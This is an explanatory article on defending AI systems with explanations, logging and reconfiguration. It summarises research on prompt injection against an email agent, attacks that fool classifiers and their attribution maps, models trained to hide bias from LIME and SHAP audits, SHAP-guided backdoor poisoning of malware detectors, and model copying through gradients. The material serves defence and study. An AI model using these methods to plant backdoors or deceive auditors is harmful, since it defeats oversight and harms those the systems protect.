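# Explainability, observability and continual reconfiguration as defences for AI systems under attack

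## Explanation, observability and reconfiguration in a system under attack

Explainability, observability and reconfiguration can help to defend an artificial intelligence (AI) system against attack. An explainable system gives reasons for its outputs. An observable system records or exposes enough for its defenders to tell what is happening inside it. Defenders can change a reconfigurable system while it is in service, as new attacks appear. Engineers often propose the three together, because knowing what an attack did is of little use to a team that cannot change the system. All three also carry a risk, because a view into a system may help attackers as well as defenders.

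AI systems that detect attacks need this sort of defence, and so do AI systems that are themselves the target. The first kind includes malware detectors, which separate harmful programs from harmless ones, and spam filters, which do the same for email. The second kind is mainly language models (the systems behind chatbots) and agents, which are language models that can act by browsing the web, running code or sending messages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, works on both. NIST's *AI Research* page on security and resilience, updated in August 2026, says AI gives defenders new tools but warns that existing security guidance cannot fully deal with attacks specific to machine learning.

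In practice the two kinds overlap. Spammers rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through, so a detector is a target too. Companies often protect a language model with a guard, a classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs, so one AI system detects attacks on another.

### Four kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, first sorts attacks by whether they target predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, or generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Most of what follows concerns four of the catalogue's many entries.

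In an evasion attack, someone leaves a trained model unchanged but alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of doctored images of stop signs that a vision system classified as speed-limit signs. Malware authors can similarly scramble a program's code without changing what the program does. In *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021) point out that this gets past scanners that look for known snippets of code.

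Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. A spammer who controls some of the accounts that report junk mail can deliberately mislabel messages, and a filter that retrains on those reports will get worse. Each round of learning from outside data gives a poisoner another chance, so poisoning is the natural attack on a defence that relies on retraining.

The other two attacks target language models. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. The attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the agent. For instance, an assistant with access to someone's inbox might open a message containing an order to forward private mail elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks that a user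 types in directly.

### What the three properties are, and what they are not

An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output, intended for a person or a program. One common form is feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the output. For a malware detector, the features might be the permissions a program requests or the system functions it calls.

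People easily mistake an explanation for a true account of the computation. A large neural network reaches its output through billions of additions and multiplications, which nobody can read as reasons. Any explanation short enough to use is therefore a simplification, produced by a second method or by the model itself. Specialists call an explanation faithful if it matches what the model did, but an unfaithful one can still read well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on reasoning traces, the text in which a language model works through a task before it acts or answers. The traces did not always match the model's underlying reasoning. Eigner and colleagues describe work in which researchers attacked the explanation method itself, including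 by poisoning, so that a defender who trusted the explanation would look in the wrong place.

Even a faithful explanation may do no good. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), the product of a three-day workshop of 30 experts, argues that an explanation must also suit its audience and connect to some power to intervene. The argument concerns legal compliance, but much the same applies to a security analyst responding to an attack.

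Observability is how far defenders can tell a system's internal state from what it records or exposes. In control theory, where the term comes from, a system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from its outputs. That is a much stronger condition than keeping logs, which the EU AI Act will require of high-risk systems. A log contains only what somebody decided in advance to record. An agent might log every web page it opens and every button it presses, yet its operators might still be unable to tell whether it pressed the last button for the user or because of text on the page. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish auditability, which lets investigators reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, which lets them understand those actions.

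They add that monitoring should run independently of the agent and should not rely on the agent's own reports. This is important under attack because an attacker who has redirected an agent through an injection also controls what the agent reports about itself.

Observability also creates security and privacy risks. Logs often hold users' messages and the details of tool calls, which makes them worth stealing, and Bengio and colleagues note that Google's security guidance for agents treats logs as something to secure in their own right. Jenkins and colleagues illustrate the privacy risk with a medical agent that needs an audit trail because it can do serious damage, but whose audit trail is full of patients' intimate details. They suggest layered logs with restricted access, which would help, though someone still has to decide who may read what.

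Reconfiguration is any change to a deployed system made in response to attacks, such as a new rule, a new threshold, a swapped model, or retraining. Continual learning is a form of reconfiguration in which a model trains repeatedly on new data without starting afresh. Scheduled updates differ because they are triggered by the date. If a vendor ships a new model every quarter, that model may or may not deal with last week's attack. Scheduled retraining counters concept drift, the change over time in the data a model meets. Eigner and colleagues note that models degrade as the world changes, and this happens even when nobody is attacking. Reconfiguration starts from evidence of an attack, and its speed matters because an attacker can keep using a weakness until the change arrives.

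An attacker would also like to be able to change the system. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from telephone networks that operators run from a central software controller. The controller lets operators reroute traffic quickly, but an intruder who captures it can also reroute or drop traffic, or disable whole sections of the network.

### The loop

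The three properties join up in a loop: observe, explain, change, test, and observe again.

For example, staff at a company report several fraudulent invoices that got past the mail filter, and the security team pulls the records for those messages (observe). An attribution method shows that the filter classified them as harmless mainly because the fraudsters had sent them from old internet domains (explain). The team reduces the weight the filter gives to domain age (change) and runs the new version on past attacks, ordinary mail and fresh variants of the invoices (test). Then it puts the filter back into service and watches what the fraudsters do next.

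Each missing step causes a different problem. Without observation, defenders learn about an attack from its consequences and have to guess what to change. Wang, Zhang and Li (2026) make this general point about radio networks in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, where they explain that a system that cannot observe disturbances or their effects cannot form a feedback loop, so it has no basis for adapting. Without the ability to change the system, defenders can explain a failure well but cannot stop it from recurring.

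Testing is the step busy teams are most likely to skip. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent which adjusts its behaviour after a mistake may create new vulnerabilities. They also note that a system which has passed an audit may behave differently once its developers modify it or connect it to other tools. Each change therefore makes the last test results a little less trustworthy. In the mail filter example, lowering the weight for domain age might let in other fraud or send a supplier's genuine invoices to the junk folder. If nobody observes the system again after the change, the team will miss the attackers' response and keep believing the old figures.

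Explanation is the hardest step to call essential, because a team can retrain a filter on the messages it missed without finding out why it missed them, and sometimes that will work. But retraining alone might only cover those messages. Explaining the failure first may reveal the weakness behind a group of attacks, though how often it does so is an empirical question.

### Resilience and robustness

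Robustness is a system's ability to stop an attack from succeeding, and resilience is its ability to keep working, limit the harm and recover when an attack does succeed. Wang and colleagues count robustness as one component of resilience, but separating the two is more useful for judging a defence, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose injections almost never fool one email agent, but it can send and delete anything in the mailbox and nobody can undo its actions. A second agent is easier to fool but can only write drafts for its owner to approve. The first agent is more robust, but the second is more resilient and would be safer for many jobs.

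Robustness and resilience also need different measures. The natural measure of robustness is how often attacks succeed. For resilience, Wang and colleagues propose measures such as how far performance drops, how long a system lasts before it collapses, and how long it takes to recover.

The idea of resilience came to AI from resilience engineering and the study of networks and infrastructure, where designers had already distinguished it from related goals. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (2026) gives the usual distinctions. Reliability is a low probability of failure, and fault tolerance is the capacity to handle failures that the designer has defined in advance. Resilience extends to uncertain and changing conditions, including deliberate attacks, which designers cannot fully list in advance.

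Eigner and colleagues applied this to AI in their 2021 research agenda. Combining NIST's several definitions, they defined a resilient system as one that anticipates disruptive events, keeps its essential functions running through them (in a degraded state if need be), and recovers as quickly as its job requires. They also complained that deep-learning malware detectors produced results without explanations, and that researchers mostly evaluated them on old threats and rarely tested their resilience to new ones.

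More recent work puts more emphasis on continuous change. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) divides the history of computer security into five periods, from the isolated and barely protected machines of the 1970s to a present in which AI agents take part in defence. It describes security in this last period as a continuous cycle of sensing, reasoning, acting and learning, which is close to the loop above but with more of the work done by software. The argument is theoretical and rests largely on game theory. It gives good reasons to want such a cycle but does not settle whether one would hold up against real attackers.

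### The adaptive attacker

Attackers study defences, and an adaptive attacker uses what they learn about how a defence works to change the attack to suit it. A defence tested only against a stored collection of old attacks has therefore not been tested against an adaptive attacker.

*White paper* (2026), a paper on moving civilian research into defence, warns that an adversary can use decoys, spoofed sensors or biased training data to probe for the conditions that testing did not cover. Bengio and colleagues report a similar warning from CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, about tests in which attackers try to hijack agents. Defences that hold against the attacks already tried can remain open to new ones, so the tests have to keep changing. Fixed defences have a poor record, as the later case of jailbreak guards illustrates.

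Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker knows. The range runs from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's internal parameters, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs. For a tester, the cautious assumption is that the attacker at least knows the design. Designs get out through published papers, product documentation and former employees, and an attacker with enough queries can work out a good deal unaided. If a defence works only while its design is secret, its test results stop being valid once the design gets out, and the defender may not know that it has.

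When a test with an adaptive attacker fails to break a defence, it shows only that those particular people did not break it with the time and money they had. This is weaker than a proof of security, but far more informative than a high score against older attacks.

### Measuring a defence when attacks are rare

Three rates come up repeatedly. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses.

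Rates like these can give a badly wrong impression when attacks are rare. Suppose a language model handles 1,000,000 exchanges and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. That makes 100 malicious exchanges and 999,900 harmless ones. A detector that catches 95% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
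| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All exchanges | about 1,095 | about 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

About 9% of the alarms are real (95 of roughly 1,095), so an analyst would check eleven or twelve alarms for every attack found. For half the alarms to be real, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate tenfold, to about 0.01%. Overall accuracy is not a useful guide, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

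If the attackers then adapt so that the detector catches only 20 of the 100 malicious exchanges, missed attacks rise from 5 to 80, but the number of alarms falls from about 1,095 to about 1,020. A team watching only the length of its queue could easily attribute that 7% drop to a quiet day.

Attack success rates need similar care, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So it matters whether a published rate is for a single attempt or for repeated attempts.

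The cases that follow differ a good deal in age and in scale, and the same four questions apply to each:

- How does the defence work, and which steps of the loop does it include?
- What did the testers measure, and on what mixture of attacks and harmless inputs?
- Did the attacker in the test know about the defence and adapt to it?
- What did the defence give away, whether in explanations, scores, logs or a new route for poisoning?

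## Feature attributions in image and malware classifiers

Researchers have used feature attributions for both defence and attack. One team fed them to a detector of manipulated images, and another used them to choose which features of a malware classifier an attacker should corrupt. Both teams used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method based on game theory that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

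### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. If the players join one at a time, the amount each adds to the total depends on who has already joined. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds over every order in which the team could assemble. In SHAP, the players are input features and the winnings are the change in the model's output.

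Suppose a malware classifier for phones uses two features. Feature A is an app's request to read text messages, and feature B is its request to start whenever the phone starts. The malware score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
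| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two values sum to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Together the features add 0.3 more than they would separately, and the method splits this extra amount equally between them. B therefore gets 0.25, even though it adds only 0.1 on its own.

For any number of features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

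Here N is the set of all n features, S is any set of features that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

This is hard to compute, partly because the number of groups doubles with every extra feature. Twenty features give more than a million groups, and a malware classifier may have thousands of features. SHAP software therefore relies on shortcuts and estimates, with special versions for decision trees and neural networks. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a background set of ordinary examples. The result therefore depends partly on which examples the user picks. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) explains that SHAP values must add up to the difference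 between the prediction and the average prediction for the background set. In the phone example, that average is 0.1.

LIME, a related method, makes many small changes to one input, records how the model responds, and fits a simple linear model to the responses. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only query access to a model, so an outsider who has it can compute explanations too.

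### A detector for manipulated images

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing pixel colours too slightly for anyone to notice. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, reasoned that such an image should produce an odd explanation even though it looks normal. They drew on an argument by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers use both robust and fragile features. Robust features, such as a car's wheels, survive small changes to the image. Fragile features predict the right class well, but people do not notice them and a small change can flip them. If an attacker alters a picture of a car until the classifier labels it a cat, the evidence for "cat" should therefore be an unusual mixture of features.

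Fidel and colleagues computed SHAP values for the neurons in the classifier's penultimate layer. They used neurons rather than pixels because neurons this late in a network respond to larger patterns in the image. In one of their classifiers, the layer had 64 neurons, each with a SHAP value for each of ten classes, so every image had 640 values. They called these values the image's signature and trained a second, smaller neural network to tell the signatures of normal images from those of manipulated ones. In one example, the signature of a manipulated car image kept two of the five distinctive bands found in ordinary car signatures and gained part of a pattern typical of cats.

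They tested the detector on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of subjects such as cars and cats, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The underlying classifiers were right 93.39% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.25% on MNIST. They created the manipulated images using a range of published attack methods.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images in the test | 9,339 | 9,910 |
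| Manipulated images in the test | 7,995 | 9,679 |
| AUC, attack methods seen in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| AUC, attack methods left out of training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the last row, Fidel and colleagues left out one attack method at a time, trained the detector on the rest and tested it on the omitted method. The scores hardly changed, which is the best evidence in the paper that the detector had learned something these attacks have in common.

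The scores are a weaker guide to how the detector would perform in service, because nearly half of the test images were manipulated. Fidel and colleagues report high detection rates for most attack methods at a false positive rate of 5%. If attacks were as rare as in the earlier example (1 in 10,000), the detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms per million images and find at most 100 attacks.

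The attackers in the test did not know about the detector. Some of the attack methods had full access to the image classifier, but they were designed only to fool it, not to produce a normal-looking signature. Fidel and colleagues leave attacks designed around their detector to future work. They say such attacks would not be trivial because the SHAP calculation is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot simply use calculus to find the pixel changes that would make a signature look more normal. This is a real obstacle, but it may not last. The same paper cites work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who got past ten earlier detectors of manipulated images.

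One advantage of the design is that it reveals little, because the explanations pass between programs inside the defender's own system and need not be shown to users.

### Fooling a classifier and its explanation together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, had already tested whether an attacker who knows about the explanation can control it. They studied attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier. Their results partly support Fidel and colleagues' idea, because ordinary attacks produced maps that looked wrong on inspection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore designed an attack to make the classifier assign the image to a class of the attacker's choice while producing a map that looked like the one for the original image.

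The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against two classifiers and four methods of making attribution maps. The attacker had complete access to the classifier and the explanation method. Across the eight combinations, between 96% and 100% of attempts produced the wrong class the attacker had chosen, about the same as for an ordinary attack. The researchers compared each map with the map for the original image by dividing the area the two had in common by the total area they covered. The average was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for one. The attack also fooled a competition-winning model for classifying skin lesions, again with maps that looked normal.

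Zhang and colleagues then targeted explanations unrelated to the image, such as a highlighted patch of random shape and position. The attack still produced the chosen wrong class at least 99% of the time, with maps that resembled the random patch. They concluded that each explanation method captures only one aspect of how a network behaves, so an attacker has to control only that aspect and can change the rest.

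A separate defence compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for a smoothed copy, and it caught about 99% of the doubly deceptive images. After the researchers adapted the attack to evade this defence, the detection rate fell to 16.5% for images aimed at one explanation method and 3.4% for images aimed at another, while the maps stayed about as convincing as before.

An image built to look normal under one explanation method usually looked about as odd under the others as an ordinary attack would. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest running several methods at once, but they did not test this, and they acknowledge that an attacker could try to fool all of them together. They also trained one of the four explanation methods on examples of the attack, which made its maps for manipulated images easy to tell from normal ones again.

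SHAP was not among the four methods, so these results do not show that Fidel and colleagues' detector would fail. The adding-up property even gives SHAP some protection. If an attacker raises the model's output for "cat", the SHAP values have to change by at least as much in total:

$$|f(x') - f(x)| = \Bigl|\sum_i (\phi_i' - \phi_i)\Bigr| \le \sum_i |\phi_i' - \phi_i|$$

where x is the original image, x′ is the manipulated one, and φ and φ′ are their SHAP values. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar bound for integrated gradients, another method whose attributions add up. As they point out, the bound does not rule out an effective attack, because the required change may be smaller than the change a defender would notice. An attacker could spread it thinly over many features. Against a signature detector, the attacker would not even need to preserve the signature of the original car, since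 a signature like that of a genuine cat would do just as well.

### Models built to hide their reasons

In the attacks described so far, an outsider manipulates the input. Slack and colleagues considered an adversary who owns the model. In their scenario, a company wants to use a biased model for decisions about credit or bail, but has to let customers and regulators query it. They will run LIME or SHAP on the model, and the company wants the explanations to hide the bias.

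LIME and SHAP work by feeding the model altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real record. Slack and colleagues trained a model to detect these inputs and classify them by an irrelevant feature, while classifying real records by race or gender alone. Because LIME and SHAP learn mainly from the altered inputs, they reported the irrelevant feature.

The researchers tested this on three datasets: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the trick, with one irrelevant feature as a decoy, removed race or gender from first place in the explanation.

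| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP | 84% | 100% | 85% |

With two decoy features, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's adding-up property, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one stands out. To fool SHAP, the dishonest owner also had to give up some of the biased model's behaviour. On real records, the models built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the original biased model, but those built to fool SHAP did so in only 75% to 91% of cases. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, which is another reason to use more than one method.

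Researchers were still working on a remedy for this attack in 2025. One attempt, *SHLIME* (2025), uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as its reference.

An auditor who compared these particular models' decisions on real records for Black defendants with those for everyone else would have seen the bias without any explanation method. The models had to stay biased on real records, or the owner would have gained nothing. The same comparison would not find a backdoor, which is a hidden fault that appears only when an input carries the attacker's chosen pattern.

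### Choosing which features to poison

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, used SHAP to plant backdoors. Security companies need enormous numbers of labelled programs for training, and they get many of them from shared feeds to which anybody can submit files. An attacker could submit harmless programs that carry a certain pattern of feature values. Antivirus engines would correctly label these programs harmless, so the attacker wouldn't have to tamper with any labels. A classifier trained on the programs might learn to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless program, and the attacker could later add it to malware.

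Attackers can evade a commercial product without poisoning its training data. Severi and colleagues cite as an example the bypass of Cylance's antivirus that Skylight Cyber published in July 2019. A backdoor takes more work at the start but may then let many different pieces of malware through.

The attacker must choose which features to use, and one of the classifiers in the study had 2,351. SHAP values let the attacker find the features that most influence the verdict and the values that push it towards "harmless". Severi and colleagues tested the resulting patterns on three kinds of file. They counted only malware that the clean model had caught, so detection before the attack was 100% by definition.

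| Dataset | Classifier | Training data poisoned | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (1.1 million Windows programs) | Decision trees | 1% | under 3% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 1% | about 5% |
| Contagio (10,000 PDF files) | Random forest | 1.5% | 21% |
| Drebin (about 129,000 Android apps) | Linear model | 2% | 43% |

The pattern for the decision trees used only 8 features, and the one for the neural network used 32. On EMBER, 1% of the training data is 6,000 files. With only 1,500 files, the best pattern still pushed detection by the decision trees below what guessing would achieve. Accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed (by less than 0.1% on average for the decision trees), so a vendor running routine tests would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

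The EMBER figures in the table assume an attacker who can set any feature at will, which is unrealistic because careless changes will break a program. When Severi and colleagues built a tool to mark real Windows programs, only 17 features were safe to change, and the attack became weaker. Even so, between 61% and 66% of the malware they managed to mark kept its malicious behaviour.

The researchers also tested attackers who had no direct access to the model and received no explanations from the vendor. One attacker could only send queries and estimated SHAP values from the answers. Still using only 17 features and 1% poisoning, this attacker cut the decision trees' detection of marked malware to about 45%, but the attack took a lot of computing time. Another attacker worked out the pattern on a substitute model and cut detection to about 55%.

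### Filtering out the poisoned files

Severi and colleagues tried three defences that filter suspicious files out of the training data. The first looks for tight clusters, the second for a statistical trace that poisoned files may leave as a group (spectral signatures), and the third for files that are easy to separate from the rest (isolation forest). They assumed, fairly generously, that the defender had some clean data and knew the attacker would target the most important features.

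The isolation forest gave the clearest results. The table compares two kinds of pattern, both limited to the 17 safe features. Conspicuous patterns combine influential features with rare values, while blended patterns use combinations of values that many real harmless programs share.

| Classifier and pattern | Detection after attack | Detection after filtering | Poisoned files removed (of 6,000) | Clean harmless files removed |
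|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, conspicuous | 59% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Decision trees, blended | 83% | 84% | 204 | 8,927 |
| Neural network, conspicuous | 41% | 99.99% | 6,000 | 14,512 |
| Neural network, blended | 85% | 80% | 175 | 13,289 |

The filter found every conspicuous file but almost none of the blended ones. Spectral signatures did better against the blended pattern on the neural network, restoring detection to 97%, but they also removed 45,000 clean harmless files. On the decision trees, they slightly lowered detection.

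The attacker must therefore choose between a strong attack that a good filter can remove and a weaker one that is hard to find. With the weaker attack, about one in six of the marked malicious files still get through, which might well be enough for someone who sends out thousands.

Feature importance also helped the defender. The isolation forest worked only when Severi and colleagues restricted it to the 32 most important features. On all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. So a vendor that trains on outside data has good reason to compute attributions for its own model, because they show where an attacker would probably put a backdoor.

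### Copying a model through its explanations

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can practise attacks on it without sending the defender any queries that might look suspicious. The copy also gives the attacker nearly the full access that Zhang and colleagues assumed. Explanations can make a detector much easier to copy.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies gradients, which show how fast a model's output changes as each input feature changes. Many attribution maps for images are computed from gradients. For a linear model, a single gradient reveals all the weights. For example, the gradient of f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ is (3, −2) for every input.

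They then proved that an attacker who can see gradients can copy a neural network with one hidden layer of a common type using on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of hidden units. This holds however many input features there are. Without gradients, copying the network takes on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of input features. For 100 hidden units and 784 input pixels, this is the difference between hundreds of queries and tens of thousands, ignoring constant factors. The method works because such a network divides the input space into regions and behaves like a linear model within each one, so the gradient is constant there. If the gradient differs between two nearby inputs, a boundary lies between them, and the change in the gradient gives the weights of the hidden unit responsible for that boundary, up to a plus or minus sign that a later step settles.

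The theorem covers only simple networks, but the advantage carries over to larger ones in practice. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. It reports that Milli and colleagues' copy of an MNIST classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only labels. Copying two larger image networks took roughly a tenth as many queries with gradients as with labels alone.

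Other kinds of explanation also leak information about the model. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned £2,000 more". An attacker can use this to work out roughly where the model's decision boundary lies. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, 1,000 queries with counterfactuals were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time on a standard set of census records. In another, counterfactuals helped attackers copy classifiers used in cybersecurity. An earlier attack by Oksuz's group used LIME and SHAP to decide which queries to send next, and it closely copied a simple model for breast cancer data with 100 queries. The same approach failed on images, where the importance of a single pixel provides very little information.

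Explanations sometimes leak personal data. In one study, attackers reconstructed people's private inputs from Shapley value reports produced with commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Explanations may also help an attacker work out whether a particular record was in the training data, though results vary a lot and in some settings were close to random guessing.

Oksuz and colleagues warn against attributing all of these attacks' success to explanations. A fair test compares the same attacker with and without the explanation, but many studies changed several other things at the same time. One attack on training data did well with explanations, but a version without them also beat older methods by a wide margin. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

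As of 2026, researchers have documented how attackers use explanations in much more detail than how defenders use them. Both proofs and experiments support the claim that explanations help attackers copy a model. Fidel and colleagues' evidence that explanations can help detect attacks comes from tests against attackers who did not know the detector was there.

### Who should see an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five routes by which an attacker could obtain an explanation, and each needs a different kind of control.

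| How the attacker gets the explanation | What could limit it |
|---|---|
| The service returns it along with a prediction | Restricting who receives explanations and how detailed they are |
| The attacker works it out from ordinary predictions | Limiting queries (switching off explanations does not help) |
| Somebody else's explanation leaks, or they share it | Treating explanations as confidential data |
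| The attacker has inside access to training or debugging | Internal access controls |
| The owner has published a simplified version of the model | Deciding not to publish it, since nobody can recall it afterwards |

The defender's own engineers and programs should get full numerical attributions, which they need to run a detector like Fidel and colleagues' or to look for backdoors. Neither job requires outsiders to see the numbers. The defender should protect the stored values as carefully as the model itself.

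Customers of a security product can usually make do with less detailed explanations. A customer can act on "This app asks to read your text messages and start with your phone", which tells an attacker far less than a list of exact scores for every feature. Raw gradients should stay inside the company. Adding a little noise to detailed explanations protects against model copying less well than leaving out the detail. In one image study in the review, simple noise changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Security analysts may need more detail, although whether explanations improve their decisions is a separate question.

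People who have been refused a loan have a stronger claim to a specific reason, and a counterfactual is often the most useful kind. The lender could give each applicant one counterfactual about their own case. Oksuz and colleagues report that offering several varied counterfactuals made the model easier to copy, and that explanation reports are themselves sensitive because they can reveal a person's data.

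Auditors need more access than anyone else outside the company. Explanations alone are not enough, because the owner may have built the model to pass an inspection that relies on them, so auditors should also test the model's decisions on real records they choose themselves. To look for backdoors, they would need to examine the training data as well.

Restricting explanations makes attacks harder but does not remove the threat. The attacker in Severi and colleagues' study did serious damage using only ordinary queries and poisoned files.

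## Security analysts working with explained alerts

Many of the people who would use explanations for defence are analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Researchers have often asked analysts what they think of explanations, but have run far fewer experiments on whether explanations improve analysts' decisions.

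### From alert to decision

Monitoring tools raise an alert when, for example, someone repeatedly fails to log in or a laptop contacts an address associated with malware. A central SIEM (security information and event management) system collects the alerts and combines related ones. A tier 1 analyst then closes each alert or escalates it to tier 2 analysts, who investigate further. Tier 3 analysts look for attacks that the tools missed and refine the detection rules.

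*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that large operations receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day, of which SOCs ignore 62%. Analysts who see one harmless alert after another start to distrust them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. Alert fatigue may have contributed to the 2013 theft of customers' card data from Target, the US retailer. Target's new detection tool found the malware and the company's team in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the team in Minneapolis took no action.

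Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) retell that case in *99% False Positives*. They surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. They recruited through senior managers, so the sample is not random. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. One respondent said that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of alerts were false and that the team still had to look at every one.

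That 99% is one person's estimate, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of it consisted of benign triggers, in which the tool correctly detects a suspicious pattern that has a legitimate cause. One SOC had a customer that sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm.

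### Evidence an analyst can check

If a trained model had raised that alarm, a feature attribution would have given most of the weight to the words "drop table". This would faithfully explain the model's output, but it would not help the analyst, who needs to know that the customer sells furniture.

Rastogi and colleagues give a similar example, a log entry recording a failed login for a non-existent user called "admin". SHAP would give high scores to "invalid user", "admin" and the source IP address. An analyst would want to know whose machine has that address, whether it has tried other accounts, and whether any attempt succeeded. The scores show which parts of the entry influenced the model's output, but they don't provide this information.

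Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees used this kind of outside fact to close alarms. One team investigated heavy traffic between a customer and another company before finding out that the customer had just bought that company. Another team was puzzled when a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, which turned out to be a day off there. Interviewees also wanted to see the raw data that had set off the alarm, because many commercial tools give a one-sentence description and their detection logic is secret.

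An explanation justifies closing an alert only if it includes a fact that makes an innocent cause likely, and escalating it only if it includes a fact that an innocent cause can't explain. In both cases, the analyst must be able to look the fact up. Analysts can use a list of weighted features to decide where to start looking, but it can't replace the evidence.

### What practitioners ask for

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. Seven were managers and only two were security analysts, so the results reflect the industry as a whole more than tier 1. Participants saw four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past examples, and the history of the file or address in question. Each kind initially appealed to at least 14 of the 18, although only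 three had seen highlighted features in a security tool before.

Participants wanted explanations for two purposes. Ten wanted to check whether the model was working correctly, and for this they mostly mentioned highlighted features and confidence scores. Nine wanted to understand the attack itself, and nobody thought a confidence score would help with that. They asked for similar cases from their own organisation in the past few months, information about who was attacking and why, and advice on what to block. Some were wary of such advice, because wrong advice could make things worse and many SOCs already have approved procedures. Mink and colleagues point out that researchers have concentrated on explanations for checking the model.

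Most participants said that wrong classifications, especially false alarms, put them off machine-learning tools. Better explanations would not address this main complaint. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of practitioners in 17 organisations, cites earlier work that also attributes low adoption to unreliable alarms, as well as to models that SOCs cannot test well enough.

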